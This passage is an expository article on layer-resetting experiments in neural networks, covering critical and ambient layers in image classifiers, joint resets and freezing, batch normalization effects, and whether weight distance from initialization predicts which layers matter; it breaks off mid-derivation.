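# Resetting layers to find where neural networks learn

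## What it means to reset a layer

Layer resetting is a method for studying trained neural networks. A researcher returns one layer's weights to the values they had before training or at an earlier point during training, leaves the other layers unchanged, and measures how much worse the network performs. Zhang, Bengio and Singer introduced the method for image classifiers in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) and found that networks tolerate resets of some layers but not others. Much of the later work is about whether the sensitive layers are, as one might guess, those whose weights moved furthest during training.

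### Layers, training and checkpoints

Each layer of a neural network takes the previous layer's outputs, multiplies them by a matrix of weights, and usually passes the result through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, so the same few weights apply at every position. For a network with $D$ layers, $\theta_d$ stands for the weights of layer $d$, counted from the input, and $(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_D)$ stands for all the weights in the network.

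Studies differ on what they count as one layer. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, reset one "module" at a time, meaning a single linear transformation such as a convolution. In residual networks (explained below), Zhang and colleagues reset a whole block of two or three convolutions. A block may fail a reset because of only one of its convolutions, so block results and module results can't be compared directly.

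Before training, a program fills each layer with random numbers, $\theta_d^0 \sim \mathcal{P}_d$, where the distribution $\mathcal{P}_d$ depends on the type of layer and on its number of inputs and outputs. The numbers are random because units that started with identical weights would receive identical updates and stay identical. Training then runs small batches of labelled examples through the network, computes how the error would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient), and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. One pass through the training examples is an epoch. Zhang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, mostly in batches of 128, and saved a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, at every epoch. Checkpoint 0 holds the random weights from before training, and checkpoint $T$ holds the final weights.

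Training error is the share of training examples the network classifies wrongly, and test error is the same share for examples kept out of training. Zhang and colleagues used test error to measure the effect of resets. Chatterji and colleagues worked mainly with training error and saw a similar pattern in both. With ten equally common classes, random guessing gives an error of 90%, so a network whose error rises to that level after a reset does no better than guessing.

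### Re-initialization, re-randomization and rewinding

All three resets start from the trained network $(\theta_1^T, \dots, \theta_D^T)$ and replace the single entry $\theta_d^T$:

- Re-initialization puts back the layer's own starting values, which gives $(\theta_1^T, \dots, \theta_{d-1}^T, \theta_d^0, \theta_{d+1}^T, \dots, \theta_D^T)$.
- Re-randomization puts in a fresh draw $\tilde\theta_d \sim \mathcal{P}_d$ from the same distribution.
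- Rewinding puts in $\theta_d^t$, the layer's own values at some checkpoint $t$ between 0 and $T$.

After the reset, the researcher evaluates the mixed network without further training. This network never existed during training. A joint reset resets several layers at once.

The terminology is less settled. Zhang and colleagues use "re-initialization" for a return to any checkpoint. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which applied the method to agents trained by trial and error, uses the term the same way and writes the operation as $\theta_i^T \leftarrow \theta_i^t$. Chatterji and colleagues use "rewinding" even for a return to checkpoint 0. The 2019 preprint called a layer "ambient" if resetting it barely reduced performance. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022) changed this to "robust" in the journal version, which has the same title, but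 kept the opposite term, "critical". In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues set no universal threshold for a negligible loss because they considered the contrast between the two groups sharp enough without one.

Re-initialization and re-randomization both erase whatever training wrote into the layer, but re-initialization restores the values that the rest of the network started training with, while re-randomization draws new ones. If training changes only $\theta_2$ in the two-layer network $f(x) = \theta_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_1 x)$, then $\theta_1^T = \theta_1^0$, and re-initializing the lower layer has no effect. The network still depends on that layer's exact values, because the upper layer has learned which of its random features go with which class. Re-randomizing the lower layer replaces those features with different ones, so the combination the upper layer learned is no longer meaningful.

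Comparing the two resets can therefore show whether the other layers have adapted to this layer's particular random starting values. If re-initialization barely affects performance but re-randomization greatly reduces it, they have. If neither has much effect, the network works with any typical random draw, which suggests that it makes little use of what the layer computes. If both greatly reduce performance, the network depends on something the layer acquired in training, and the comparison can't show whether it also depends on the particular starting values.

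### Skip connections

In a plain network such as VGG, a family of convolutional image classifiers, everything the network computes passes through every layer in turn. A residual network, or ResNet, groups its layers into blocks and gives each block a bypass called a skip connection. If $y_{i-1}$ is the input to block $i$ and $f_i$ is what its layers compute, the output is

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1}).$$

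The block adds a correction to a signal that travels on regardless. If $f_i$ vanishes, the next block still receives $y_{i-1}$.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested this by deleting parts of trained networks. They used a residual network of 110 layers in 54 blocks and a VGG network of 15 layers, both trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting one block of the residual network, so that $y_i = y_{i-1}$, made no noticeable difference in most cases. They attribute this to the number of paths through the residual network. A signal can enter or skip each of $n$ blocks, which gives $2^n$ paths from input to output, and deleting a block removes half of them. A plain network has only one path, so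 any deletion breaks it. With ten of the 54 blocks deleted, $2^{44}$ paths remained and the error was only around 20%.

The exceptions were the blocks that shrink the image, which usually come at the start of each new stage of the network. Deleting one of these did modest damage. Their input and output have different shapes, so the skip connection has to transform the signal instead of passing it on unchanged.

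Unlike a deleted block, a reset block still adds a correction to the signal on the skip connection, but it computes that correction with untrained weights. How much the reset hurts performance depends on how large the correction is relative to that signal. Even so, when a reset does little harm in a residual network, the reason may be that the skip connection carries the signal past the block, which can't happen in a plain network.

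### Normalization layers

Many networks also contain layers that rescale the signal. The commonest kind in image classifiers is batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced. For each feature it computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $x$. During training the mean and variance come from the current batch. In use there may be no batch, and, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out, a single example has a variance of zero. So the layer keeps running averages, updated at each training step by $\mu \leftarrow (1-m)\mu + m\mu_B$, where $\mu_B$ is the batch mean and $m$ is typically 0.1, and applies the stored values afterwards.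 At that rate some twenty batches replace about nine tenths of an old average. The stored numbers thus describe the network as it was at the very end of training.

Stored normalization statistics complicate resets. The statistics at any layer depend on the weights of all the layers before it. *Cross-Iteration Batch Normalization* (2020) writes out this dependence because statistics from even a few training steps ago are already out of date. Resetting layer $d$ changes the signal at every later layer, but the normalization layers there still use the means and spreads of the old signal. Part of the damage may therefore come from the stale statistics rather than from the loss of the trained weights. *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations* (2020) reports the same problem when joining parts of separately trained networks. Accuracy was only 32.4% with the stored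 statistics and significantly higher with statistics recomputed on the test examples.

One remedy leaves the weights unchanged. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a paper on pruned intrusion-detection networks, ran 200 batches of 4,096 training records through a finished model, without labels, and averaged the new means and variances. Measuring a reset network's error before and after this recalibration would separate the two sources of damage.

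Stale statistics do not always break a network, since the residual networks of Veit and colleagues contained batch normalization and still worked after layer deletions. But *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) reports that batch normalization made speech recognizers less tolerant of both re-initialization and re-randomization.

Zhang and colleagues left batch normalization and weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights toward zero, out of their main experiments because they wanted as few influences as possible that push weights or representations to change. Their ResNet-50, a residual network of 50 layers, had a test error of 34.8% on the large photograph collection ImageNet without the two techniques and 25.0% with them. Layer normalization, the usual choice in transformers, computes its mean and variance from each input, so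 it has no stored averages that can become outdated.

### Reading the heatmap

Results usually appear as a grid of coloured cells that plots layers against checkpoints. For small networks, Zhang and colleagues use a row for each layer and a column for each checkpoint. The colour of a cell shows the trained network's test error after layer $d$ is reset to its values at checkpoint $t$. An extra column on the left shows the error after re-randomization. In the far-right column, checkpoint $T$, resetting a layer changes nothing, so the cells show the error of the finished network. An extra row at the bottom shows the error with all the layers loaded from checkpoint $t$ together, which is the ordinary learning curve. For deep networks, they swap the rows and columns.

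Reading along one layer's row from left to right, one looks for the checkpoint from which the colour matches the final column and goes on matching it. If $E_d(t)$ is the error after resetting layer $d$ to checkpoint $t$, and $E$ the error of the finished network, this is the smallest $t$ for which

$$E_d(s) \le E + \epsilon \quad \text{for every } s \ge t,$$

with $\epsilon$ a tolerance that the reader chooses. After that epoch, resetting the layer costs nothing. The words "for every" matter, because a row need not improve steadily: in some ResNet-50 networks with batch normalization, Zhang and colleagues found that for many layers checkpoint 1 was a worse replacement than checkpoint 0.

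The layer's weights may keep changing after this epoch without the finished network depending on those changes. The whole network may still be unable to do the task at this epoch, and the bottom row shows whether it can. For example, a layer can match the final colour at epoch 5 while the complete network from epoch 5 still makes many errors, because the layer's own row uses the other layers from the end of training. Small differences are hard to see in colour, so the preprint repeats some of its results as line plots.

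### Measuring how far a layer moved

The change in layer $d$ over training is $\Delta_d = \theta_d^T - \theta_d^0$, a table with one entry $\Delta_{ij}$ per weight. Papers commonly turn this table into a single distance in one of four ways.

The Frobenius norm, $\|\Delta\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{ij}\Delta_{ij}^2}$, is the straight-line distance the weights have moved. It grows with the size of the layer. If every weight shifts by 0.01, a convolution with 1,728 weights moves 0.42 and one with 2,359,296 weights moves 15.4. Dividing by the square root of the number of weights $k$ removes this effect and gives the typical change per weight, which is 0.01 for both. The norm $\|\Delta\|_\infty = \max_{ij}|\Delta_{ij}|$ measures only the largest change in any single weight.

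The operator norm, $\|\Delta\|_2 = \max_{\|x\|=1}\|\Delta x\|$, is the most that the change $\Delta$ can stretch any input of length one. For a convolution, $\Delta$ is the change in the large matrix that maps the whole input image to the whole output.

The four can disagree widely. Each change in this table moves a 100 × 100 matrix by the same Frobenius distance:

| Change | Frobenius | Frobenius / √k | Largest single change | Operator |
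|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight rises by 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Every weight moves by 0.01, up or down at random | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 0.2 |
| One weight rises by 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues plotted the size-corrected Frobenius norm and the largest single change. Chatterji and colleagues plotted the operator norm and used the plain Frobenius norm in a measure of their own. None of these four quantities accounts for the inputs the layer receives or what later layers do with its output.

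### Three questions a reset can be taken to answer

Resetting a layer directly tests whether the trained network depends on that layer's learned values, by checking whether the error rises. The other layers keep their trained values, so they can't adjust to the change.

Testing whether the layer had to be trained at all requires a separate experiment, in which the researcher freezes the layer at $\theta_d^0$ from the start and trains the others. Even if resetting a layer ruins the finished network, that layer might not have needed training if the other layers had learned from the beginning to work with its random values.

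A large drop in performance after resetting a layer doesn't by itself show that the network recognizes digits, say, or stores a fact in that layer, though people also read resets this way. Scrambling the lowest layer of a plain network garbles the input to every layer above it, so digit recognition would fail even if all the work specific to digits happened higher up. Two layers may also each carry enough of a function that the network can perform it without the other, and then resetting either one alone doesn't hurt performance.

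## Critical and ambient layers in image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues first tested a small network on MNIST, an easy task of classifying handwritten digits. The dataset has 60,000 training images, each 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. The network, FCN 3 × 256, has three fully connected layers of 256 units each and a final linear layer that gives one score per digit. Re-randomizing any one of the four layers reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Re-initializing a layer to its values at checkpoint 0 seriously reduced accuracy only when it was the first layer. Any one of the other three could be re-initialized with almost no loss.

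The layers above the first are therefore ambient, but the rest of the network has adapted to their particular starting values. For example, after the final layer's 2,560 weights are reset to their random values from before training, the network still classifies the digits correctly. The layers below must have learned to produce features that those random weights turn into the right scores.

FCN 5 × 256, which has six layers, showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues also plotted this network's test loss (cross-entropy), which rises when the network assigns less probability to the correct class, even if that class still has the highest probability. The loss behaved much like the error.

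They considered whether the first layer was sensitive because gradients can grow as they pass back from the output to the input, so the bottom layers might receive the largest updates. Sensitivity should then fade gradually from bottom to top, but it stopped abruptly after the first layer. The distances the layers had moved didn't obviously match the pattern either.

### Wider networks and harder tasks

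To see what makes a layer ambient, Zhang and colleagues trained fully connected networks of different widths, five times each from different random starts. They re-initialized each layer except the first, one at a time, and averaged the rise in error. On MNIST, wider networks had a smaller average rise. The trend was the same but weaker on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes and a similar number of training images but is harder to classify. They warn that it is hard to compare the same network directly across two tasks.

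They interpret this to mean that a narrow network needs all its layers to represent the solution, while in a wide one the bottom layer is enough. In their view, the wide network's other layers act as random projections, which mix their inputs in a fixed, random way and then apply a nonlinearity. They conclude that deep networks automatically adjust their complexity to the task.

### VGG networks and ResNets

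VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 had many more critical layers than the fully connected networks did. In both, the critical layers were at the bottom and the ambient ones at the top.

ResNets had critical layers spread over their whole depth. A typical ResNet has an ordinary convolution, followed by four stages of residual blocks and a linear classifier. The number of feature channels doubles from each stage to the next. The blocks sensitive to a reset tended to be the first in their stage, and the later blocks were mostly ambient. Zhang and colleagues describe each stage as a sub-network with the same pattern of critical and ambient layers as a whole VGG network.

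The first block of a stage is also the one whose skip connection has its own weights, which transform the signal. Resetting the whole block presumably resets those weights too, leaving no trained route around the block. This may explain why resetting these blocks does so much harm, when Veit and colleagues saw only modest damage from deleting them.

In ResNets, the residual blocks that tolerated re-initialization also tolerated re-randomization, but the final linear layer tolerated only re-initialization. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the signal on the skip connection dominates what the ambient blocks add to it, so a block's particular random weights matter little. "Ambient" therefore describes both ResNet blocks that work with any typical random weights and layers in the fully connected network that work only with their original ones.

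On ImageNet, ResNet18 was more sensitive than the deeper ResNets, and many of its blocks became critical even though they had ordinary skip connections. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the network's smaller capacity, which fits their results on width. Depth could also explain it. ResNet18 has eight residual blocks and ResNet152 has fifty, so a single block of ResNet18 does a larger share of the computation, regardless of the network's total capacity.

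Some layers don't fit neatly into either group. In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues say that the layers of large networks can "morally" be sorted into robust and critical, and that re-initializing a critical layer raises the test error essentially to the level of random guessing. The sensitive blocks of a small ResNet on ImageNet suggest a more gradual transition between the two groups.

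### Resetting several layers at once

Zhang and colleagues found that every layer above the first in the FCN 5 × 256 survived a reset on its own, but resetting those five layers together to checkpoint 0 clearly broke the network. This suggests that the ambient layers are not all unnecessary, since resetting them together should then have done no harm.

This result also rules out the simplest interpretation of the experiments on width, that the upper layers only pass the trained first layer's features through random projections. If that were so, restoring the original projections would have no effect. The upper layers therefore learned something this network uses, although no single one of them is indispensable.

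They then tried resetting smaller groups of layers. Resetting two of every three layers worked slightly better than resetting all the upper layers. Resetting every other layer worked, so about half of the layers could return to their starting values at the same time.

For ResNets on CIFAR-10, the first scheme reset all the residual blocks except the first of each stage. ResNet18 performed relatively well after this, but the deeper networks did not. However, the scheme resets a much smaller share of ResNet18's blocks. Each of its stages has two blocks, so the scheme resets every other block, or 4 out of 8, compared with 12 out of 16 in ResNet50 and 46 out of 50 in ResNet152. The success with ResNet18 may therefore have the same explanation as the success with resetting every other layer of the fully connected network.

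Two more schemes suggest that the damage doesn't depend only on the number of blocks reset. In ResNet50, limiting the resets to the first and last stages helped slightly. Resetting every other block throughout the network helped more, even though it probably reset more blocks (seven or eight, compared with six). Either the blocks differ in how much they contribute, or resetting neighbouring blocks does extra damage.

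Zhang and colleagues note that one could in principle try every possible group and pick the best. There are 4,096 groups for the twelve blocks in ResNet50 and about 70 trillion for the 46 in ResNet152.

Another of their experiments, which they designed for a different purpose, gives numbers for small joint resets. They wanted to make networks harder to attack with adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. At each evaluation they chose some stages at random and replaced one residual block in each with one of four sets of random weights, drawn in advance. They used modified ResNets in which every residual block had an ordinary skip connection. The accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was as follows:

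| Network | Blocks re-randomized together | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages of four blocks | 0 | 91.05% | – |
| | 1 | 89.45% | 1.60 |
| | 2 | 87.70% | 3.35 |
| Four stages of four blocks | 0 | 90.08% | – |
| | 1 | 89.64% | 0.44 |
| | 2 | 89.13% | 0.95 |
| | 4 | 88.24% | 1.84 |

The drop is almost proportional to the number of blocks. In the larger network each one costs a little under half a point, whether it is replaced alone or with three others. These resets never touched two blocks in the same stage, and they left at least three quarters of the blocks trained, so they don't show how the losses add up in the larger groups that failed. (As a defence the method had mixed success. With four blocks replaced, accuracy under a weak attack rose from 8.45% to 69.09%, but under a strong attack it only reached 5.60%.)

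### A linear account of joint failure

A simple approximation explains how layers can be dispensable one at a time but not together. For small changes in the weights, a network's output changes roughly in proportion, and the effects of the different layers add up:

$$f(x;\theta^T) \approx f(x;\theta^0) + \sum_{d=1}^{D} g_d(x)\cdot(\theta_d^T-\theta_d^0).$$

Here $f(x;\theta^0)$ is the untrained network's output for input $x$, and $g_d(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights of layer $d$ at checkpoint 0. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) uses this approximation for a two-layer network in which only the first layer changes. When several layers are trained, each contributes its own term. Resetting layer $d$ makes the difference $\theta_d^T-\theta_d^0$ zero, which removes that layer's term and leaves the others unchanged.

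Whether the answer is correct depends on the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. A positive margin means that the correct class wins. Take an invented example in which an image has a margin of −5 before training and each of four layers adds 3:

$$-5 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 7.$$

Resetting any one layer leaves a margin of 4, so all four layers would appear ambient if tested one at a time. Resetting two leaves a margin of 1, which is still enough, but resetting three leaves −2, and the network misclassifies the image. All four layers contributed equally, but no single one was needed because the trained network had more margin than it required.

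This would hardly show up in the test loss if the layers were reset one at a time. With two classes, the cross-entropy is about 0.001 at a margin of 7 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. This twentyfold increase is difficult to see on a colour scale that also has to include the loss of a broken network, which is 2.1 at a margin of −2.

The fraction of layers that can be reset in this example depends on the numbers chosen. If the untrained margin were −1 instead of −5, the trained margin would be 11, and with three layers reset it would still be 2. An untrained network usually has no strong preference for the wrong class, so a small starting deficit is often more realistic. With a small deficit, the linear account would predict that many networks tolerate larger joint resets than they do. The layers' terms also differ from image to image, and some may be negative, so the example can't predict an error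 rate.

*On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) gives the usual condition for assuming linearity: the network has enough excess parameters that its weights stay close to their starting values throughout training. Zhang and colleagues point to theoretical work on such extremely wide networks, but say that layers can behave very differently from one another in networks of more practical size.

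When the weights move further, the layers' effects also multiply together. Suppose a network has two weights, its output is their product, and training raises both from 1 to 3. The output rises from 1 to 9, whereas the linear formula gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Resetting one weight lowers the output by 6, and resetting both lowers it by 8, which is less than the sum of the two separate drops, 12. The joint drop can also be larger than the sum, for instance if two layers perform the same function.

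Measuring margins would show which of these happens in a real network. If the linear account holds, resetting the layers together should lower an image's margin by the sum of the drops from resetting each layer alone. Error rates can't be used to test this because they depend only on whether each margin is positive.

### Freezing or removing layers instead

Joint resets still test a network that trained with all its layers free to change. To find out whether the ambient layers had to be trained at all, Zhang and colleagues also froze a group of layers at their random starting values and trained only the rest, and they tried leaving the layers out altogether. For ResNet152 on ImageNet, the test errors were:

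| Treatment of the layers | Test error |
|---|---|
| All trained (full network) | 31.74% |
| One reset after training, average over layers | 32.42% |
| All frozen from the start | 35.75% |
| All removed | 41.50% |

Resetting a single layer lowers accuracy by 0.68 points on average. Freezing the layers from the start lowers it by 4.01 points, about six times as much, even though the other layers can adjust to the frozen ones throughout training. So training these layers was worthwhile, although the trained network can do without what any one of them learned.

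One reason is that freezing affects the whole group at once. In the linear account, it prevents every layer in the group from making its small contribution, whereas a single reset removes only one. The remaining layers can compensate for some of the missing contributions during training, but evidently not all of them.

Changes to a layer can also help during training in a way that resetting it later doesn't reveal. The gradients for the lower layers pass through it, and the layers above learn from its output, so its changes influence the values the other layers reach. Once they have reached those values, the network may no longer need the changes in the layer itself. The comparison can't separate this effect from the first one because it froze all the layers together. Freezing one layer at a time, and comparing each result with a reset of the same layer, would help separate them.

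Removing the frozen layers lowered accuracy by 9.76 points, so even with random weights they preserved more than half of the benefit of having trained layers there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on ImageNet the random projections and nonlinearities are needed to maintain accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 they found that a network without the layers performed about as well. The same kind of layer can therefore be unnecessary on an easy task and useful on a hard one, even though resetting a single layer may lower accuracy only slightly in both cases.

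### Batch normalization and weight decay

Since the main experiments left out batch normalization and weight decay, one might suspect that ambient layers are a symptom of incomplete training, in which some layers simply failed to learn. Zhang and colleagues checked this by repeating the single resets on ResNet50 with the two techniques switched on, and on VGG16 with weight decay. Test errors on CIFAR-10 were:

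| Network | Neither | Weight decay | Batch normalization | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 11.0% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| ResNet50 | 8.4% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 5.0% |

The contrast between critical and ambient layers remained strong under the different training conditions. Poor training is unlikely to be its main cause, since ResNet50's error fell from 8.4% to 5.0% with both techniques.

Weight decay and batch normalization did change the details. For example, resetting layers to checkpoint 1 worked poorly in ResNet50 with batch normalization, which Zhang and colleagues connect with large weight changes early in training. Both techniques also change what a reset does. Weight decay shrinks a layer's weights even when changing them would not reduce the training error, so resetting the layer restores their original size as well as their original pattern. If a batch normalization layer follows,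 its stored statistics were computed with the smaller weights, and the mismatch adds to the damage.

These experiments covered one ResNet, one VGG network and two of the many techniques used in training, so they are stronger evidence that some layers are critical and others ambient than they are for any exact list of critical layers.

### Do ambient layers make a network simpler?

Zhang and colleagues distinguish the capacity of an architecture, which depends on all the functions it could represent, from the complexity of one trained network. Large networks have enough capacity to fit even random labels, so capacity alone can't explain why they do well on new examples. The researchers suggest, based on the resets, that gradient-based training keeps complexity low by limiting the number of critical layers.

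They illustrate this with a generalization bound, a mathematical guarantee about the error on new examples. For a network $f$ with $m$ parameters, trained on $n$ examples, a bound based on counting parameters looks like this:

$$R_{\text{new}}(f) \le R_{\text{train}}(f) + B(m, n).$$

$R_{\text{new}}$ is the expected error on new examples and $R_{\text{train}}$ is the training error. The penalty $B$ grows with the number of parameters and shrinks as the number of examples increases. Now suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of the weights can return to their starting values and that this raises the training error by at most $\varepsilon$. The starting values are independent of the training data, so they don't count as fitted parameters. For the reset network $f_{\text{reset}}$, this gives

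$$R_{\text{new}}(f_{\text{reset}}) \le R_{\text{train}}(f) + \varepsilon + B((1-\rho)m, n).$$

The penalty now depends only on the weights that keep their trained values. This step is sound, but the guarantee applies to the reset network rather than the original one, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee also requires all the weights in the fraction $\rho$ to be reset together. Adding up the layers that are ambient when reset individually would give far too large a fraction.

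The FCN 5 × 256 has 465,408 weights, excluding its few bias terms. The five upper layers hold 57% of them, but these layers can't be reset together. If the alternating scheme resets layers 2, 4 and 6, it covers 133,632 weights, or 29%, because the first layer is by far the largest. That leaves 331,776 fitted weights for 60,000 training images. With a penalty of $\sqrt{m/n}$, where $m$ is the number of fitted weights and $n$ the number of training images, the reset lowers the penalty from about 2.8 to about 2.4. Both values are above 1, the highest possible error rate, so neither guarantees anything about the network's error.

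Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that bounds of this kind are usually trivial for deep networks. They add that most alternatives proposed at the time gave even worse values, and that some more refined bounds could benefit from accounting for the robustness of individual layers. Their example therefore shows how resets could be used in a theory of generalization, but it doesn't explain why these networks generalize.

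The experiments on width are also inconclusive. Wider networks had more robust upper layers, as the claim predicts, but the critical first layer also grows with width, so having few critical layers doesn't mean having few critical parameters. On MNIST, the first layer has 784 weights per unit, so doubling the width doubles the number of weights in the one layer that can't be reset.

The freezing experiment is more direct evidence against the idea that networks leave their excess capacity unused. On ImageNet, ResNet152 gained about four points of accuracy from training layers that had seemed nearly dispensable when reset one at a time. The results better fit the weaker claim that large networks spread what they learn over many layers, with enough redundancy to tolerate losing some of it.

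Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) later made a similar inference about language models in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They reason that if removing a layer doesn't affect a model's answers on common question-answering benchmarks, the layer's weights aren't needed to store the knowledge those questions require. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) objects that claims about dispensable deep layers often rest on narrow evaluations. The evaluation of image classifiers is also narrow, because "ambient" means only that resetting a layer barely changed the error on one test set.

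## Does distance from initialization predict which layers matter?

Training improves a network only by changing its weights, so it's natural to guess that layers that moved further learned more, and that resetting them does more damage. The guess has some support. Resetting a layer that didn't move changes nothing, and Zhang and colleagues report in the journal version that robust layers in many cases "hardly change throughout training". If this held for every robust layer, and every critical layer moved a long way, researchers could find the critical layers by comparing the initial and trained weights, without running the network.

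### Distances in FCN 3 × 256, VGG16 and ResNet50

Zhang and colleagues plotted two distances, the size-corrected Frobenius norm and the largest single change. Neither had an obvious correlation with the pattern in the FCN 3 × 256, where only the first layer is critical.

In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the two distances gave different results. By the size-corrected Frobenius norm, the ambient upper layers had moved less than the critical bottom layers. But some individual weights in those upper layers had changed a lot.

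Layer size may explain part of the disagreement. A layer with more weights tends to have a larger maximum change, even if its typical change is the same. In VGG16, the first convolution has 1,728 weights and a big upper convolution has 2,359,296. If the changes in both layers follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the largest change in the upper layer is typically about 45% larger than the largest in the first.

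The match with the Frobenius norm is the best evidence in these plots for the distance hypothesis, but VGG16 is a poor test of it because any quantity that decreases from the bottom layers to the top would match the pattern.

The match may also depend on the unit of distance. Layers with more inputs usually start with smaller weights. Under the common Kaiming initialization, the typical starting weight for a unit with $n$ inputs is $\sqrt{2/n}$. In VGG16, this is about 0.27 in the first convolution, where $n = 27$, and about 0.02 in the large upper convolutions, where $n = 4{,}608$. A shift of 0.01 per weight is then 4% of a typical starting weight in the first convolution and 48% in the upper ones. The upper layers could therefore have moved further than the lower ones relative to their starting weights, even though they moved less in absolute terms.

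ResNets are a better test because their critical layers are spread over the whole depth. In ResNet50 trained without weight decay or batch normalization, on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the critical layers had moved slightly further from their initial values than the others. Zhang and colleagues call this a weak correlation. The relationship was less clear in the networks trained with both techniques, which are more accurate and closer to the ones people use in practice.

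All of these are visual comparisons of heatmaps, without correlation coefficients, so "weak" and "no obvious" correlation can't be ranked precisely.

### Operator norms and singular values

Chatterji and colleagues tested two more measures on ResNet18, resetting one convolution at a time. Resetting most modules to their initial values had little effect on the training error, but the second convolution in the first block of stage 2 was critical. The distance each module had moved, measured in the operator norm, did not distinguish critical modules from non-critical ones.

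They also compared the modules' singular values. The singular value decomposition factors a matrix as

$$W = U \Sigma V^{\top},$$

where $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect vectors, and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which are the factors by which $W$ stretches inputs along different directions. The list of these values is the spectrum of $W$, and the largest is its operator norm. At different epochs of training, the spectrum of a critical module looked much like that of a non-critical one.

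A spectrum can miss the difference partly because it leaves out $U$ and $V$, which determine the directions that the layer stretches. In the MNIST network, re-initializing one of the upper layers has little effect, while re-randomizing it reduces accuracy to chance. The spectrum of the replacement weights can't predict which of these will happen, because two large random matrices from the same distribution have almost the same singular values.

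Chatterji and colleagues did see a difference when they compared activations, the signals inside the network. They used centered kernel alignment, which scores how similar two networks' activations are on the same inputs. The activations stayed similar to those of the original network after a non-critical module was rewound, but the similarity gradually declined with a critical module. Unlike a distance between weights, this score depends on what the changed weights do to real inputs.

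Another of their experiments is some evidence against the distance hypothesis. They trained the network with Adam instead of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and the pattern of critical and non-critical modules was similar. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which makes the distances that different weights move more even. If differences in movement made some modules critical, changing the optimizer should probably have changed the pattern. A proper test would compare both the distances and the reset results under the two optimizers.

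### Why epoch 1 can be a worse replacement than epoch 0

In ResNet50 with weight decay and batch normalization, Zhang and colleagues found that many layers from epoch 1 were worse replacements than the same layers from epoch 0, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is surprising because the layers from epoch 1 have had some training, which on CIFAR-10 amounts to about 390 updates in batches of 128.

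They suggest that aggressive learning at the start of training causes large changes in the weights or the normalization statistics, and that the network gradually rebalances its layers into a more robust state later, when it classifies most training examples correctly. The distances on CIFAR-10 partly support this. In a few layers, the weights were much further from their starting values at checkpoint 1 than at the end of training, so they must have moved far away early and then come partway back.

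However, a reset to checkpoint 1 replaces $\theta_d^T$ with $\theta_d^1$, so the relevant distance is the one between those two. The distances from checkpoint 0 only limit it:

$$\|\theta_d^1 - \theta_d^T\| \ge \|\theta_d^1 - \theta_d^0\| - \|\theta_d^T - \theta_d^0\|.$$

Suppose a layer is 4 units from its starting point at checkpoint 1 and 3 units away at the end of training. The distance between checkpoint 1 and the final weights is then between 1 and 7, depending on the directions, so checkpoint 1 might still be a closer replacement than checkpoint 0, the starting point. If the layer is instead 10 units away at checkpoint 1, that distance is at least 7, and checkpoint 0 is certainly closer. The early distances that Zhang and colleagues describe as "very large" may well be like the second case.

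Batch normalization and weight decay together could produce such a detour. When batch normalization directly follows a convolution, it cancels any change in the overall scale of the convolution's weights $w$. Moving along $w$ therefore has no effect on the error, which means that the gradient $g$ is perpendicular to $w$. A plain gradient step of size $\eta$ then gives

$$\|w - \eta g\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \eta^2\|g\|^2.$$

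Every such step makes the weights longer, and large gradients early in training could lengthen them considerably within one epoch. Weight decay later shrinks them again. Resetting the weights to epoch 1 would then also make the normalization statistics stale. If a convolution's weights were three times as long at epoch 1 as at the end, a normalization layer that still used the final statistics would output a signal about three times too large.

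Distance can't explain the whole anomaly, though. On CIFAR-10, only a few layers had the very large distances, but checkpoint 1 was the worse replacement for many layers. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues also saw large distances at checkpoint 1, but they say the correlation was no longer clear.

### What a small distance guarantees

Distance does put an upper limit on the effect of a reset. Let $f(x)$ be the trained network's output for input $x$, let $f_d(x)$ be the output after resetting layer $d$, and let $\Delta_d = \theta_d^T - \theta_d^0$. Keep the other layers at their trained values and move layer $d$ in a straight line back to its starting point. Suppose that the output changes by at most $K_d$ per unit of movement anywhere along this line. If we divide the line into $N$ equal steps, each step changes the output by at most $K_d\|\Delta_d\|/N$. Adding up the $N$ steps gives

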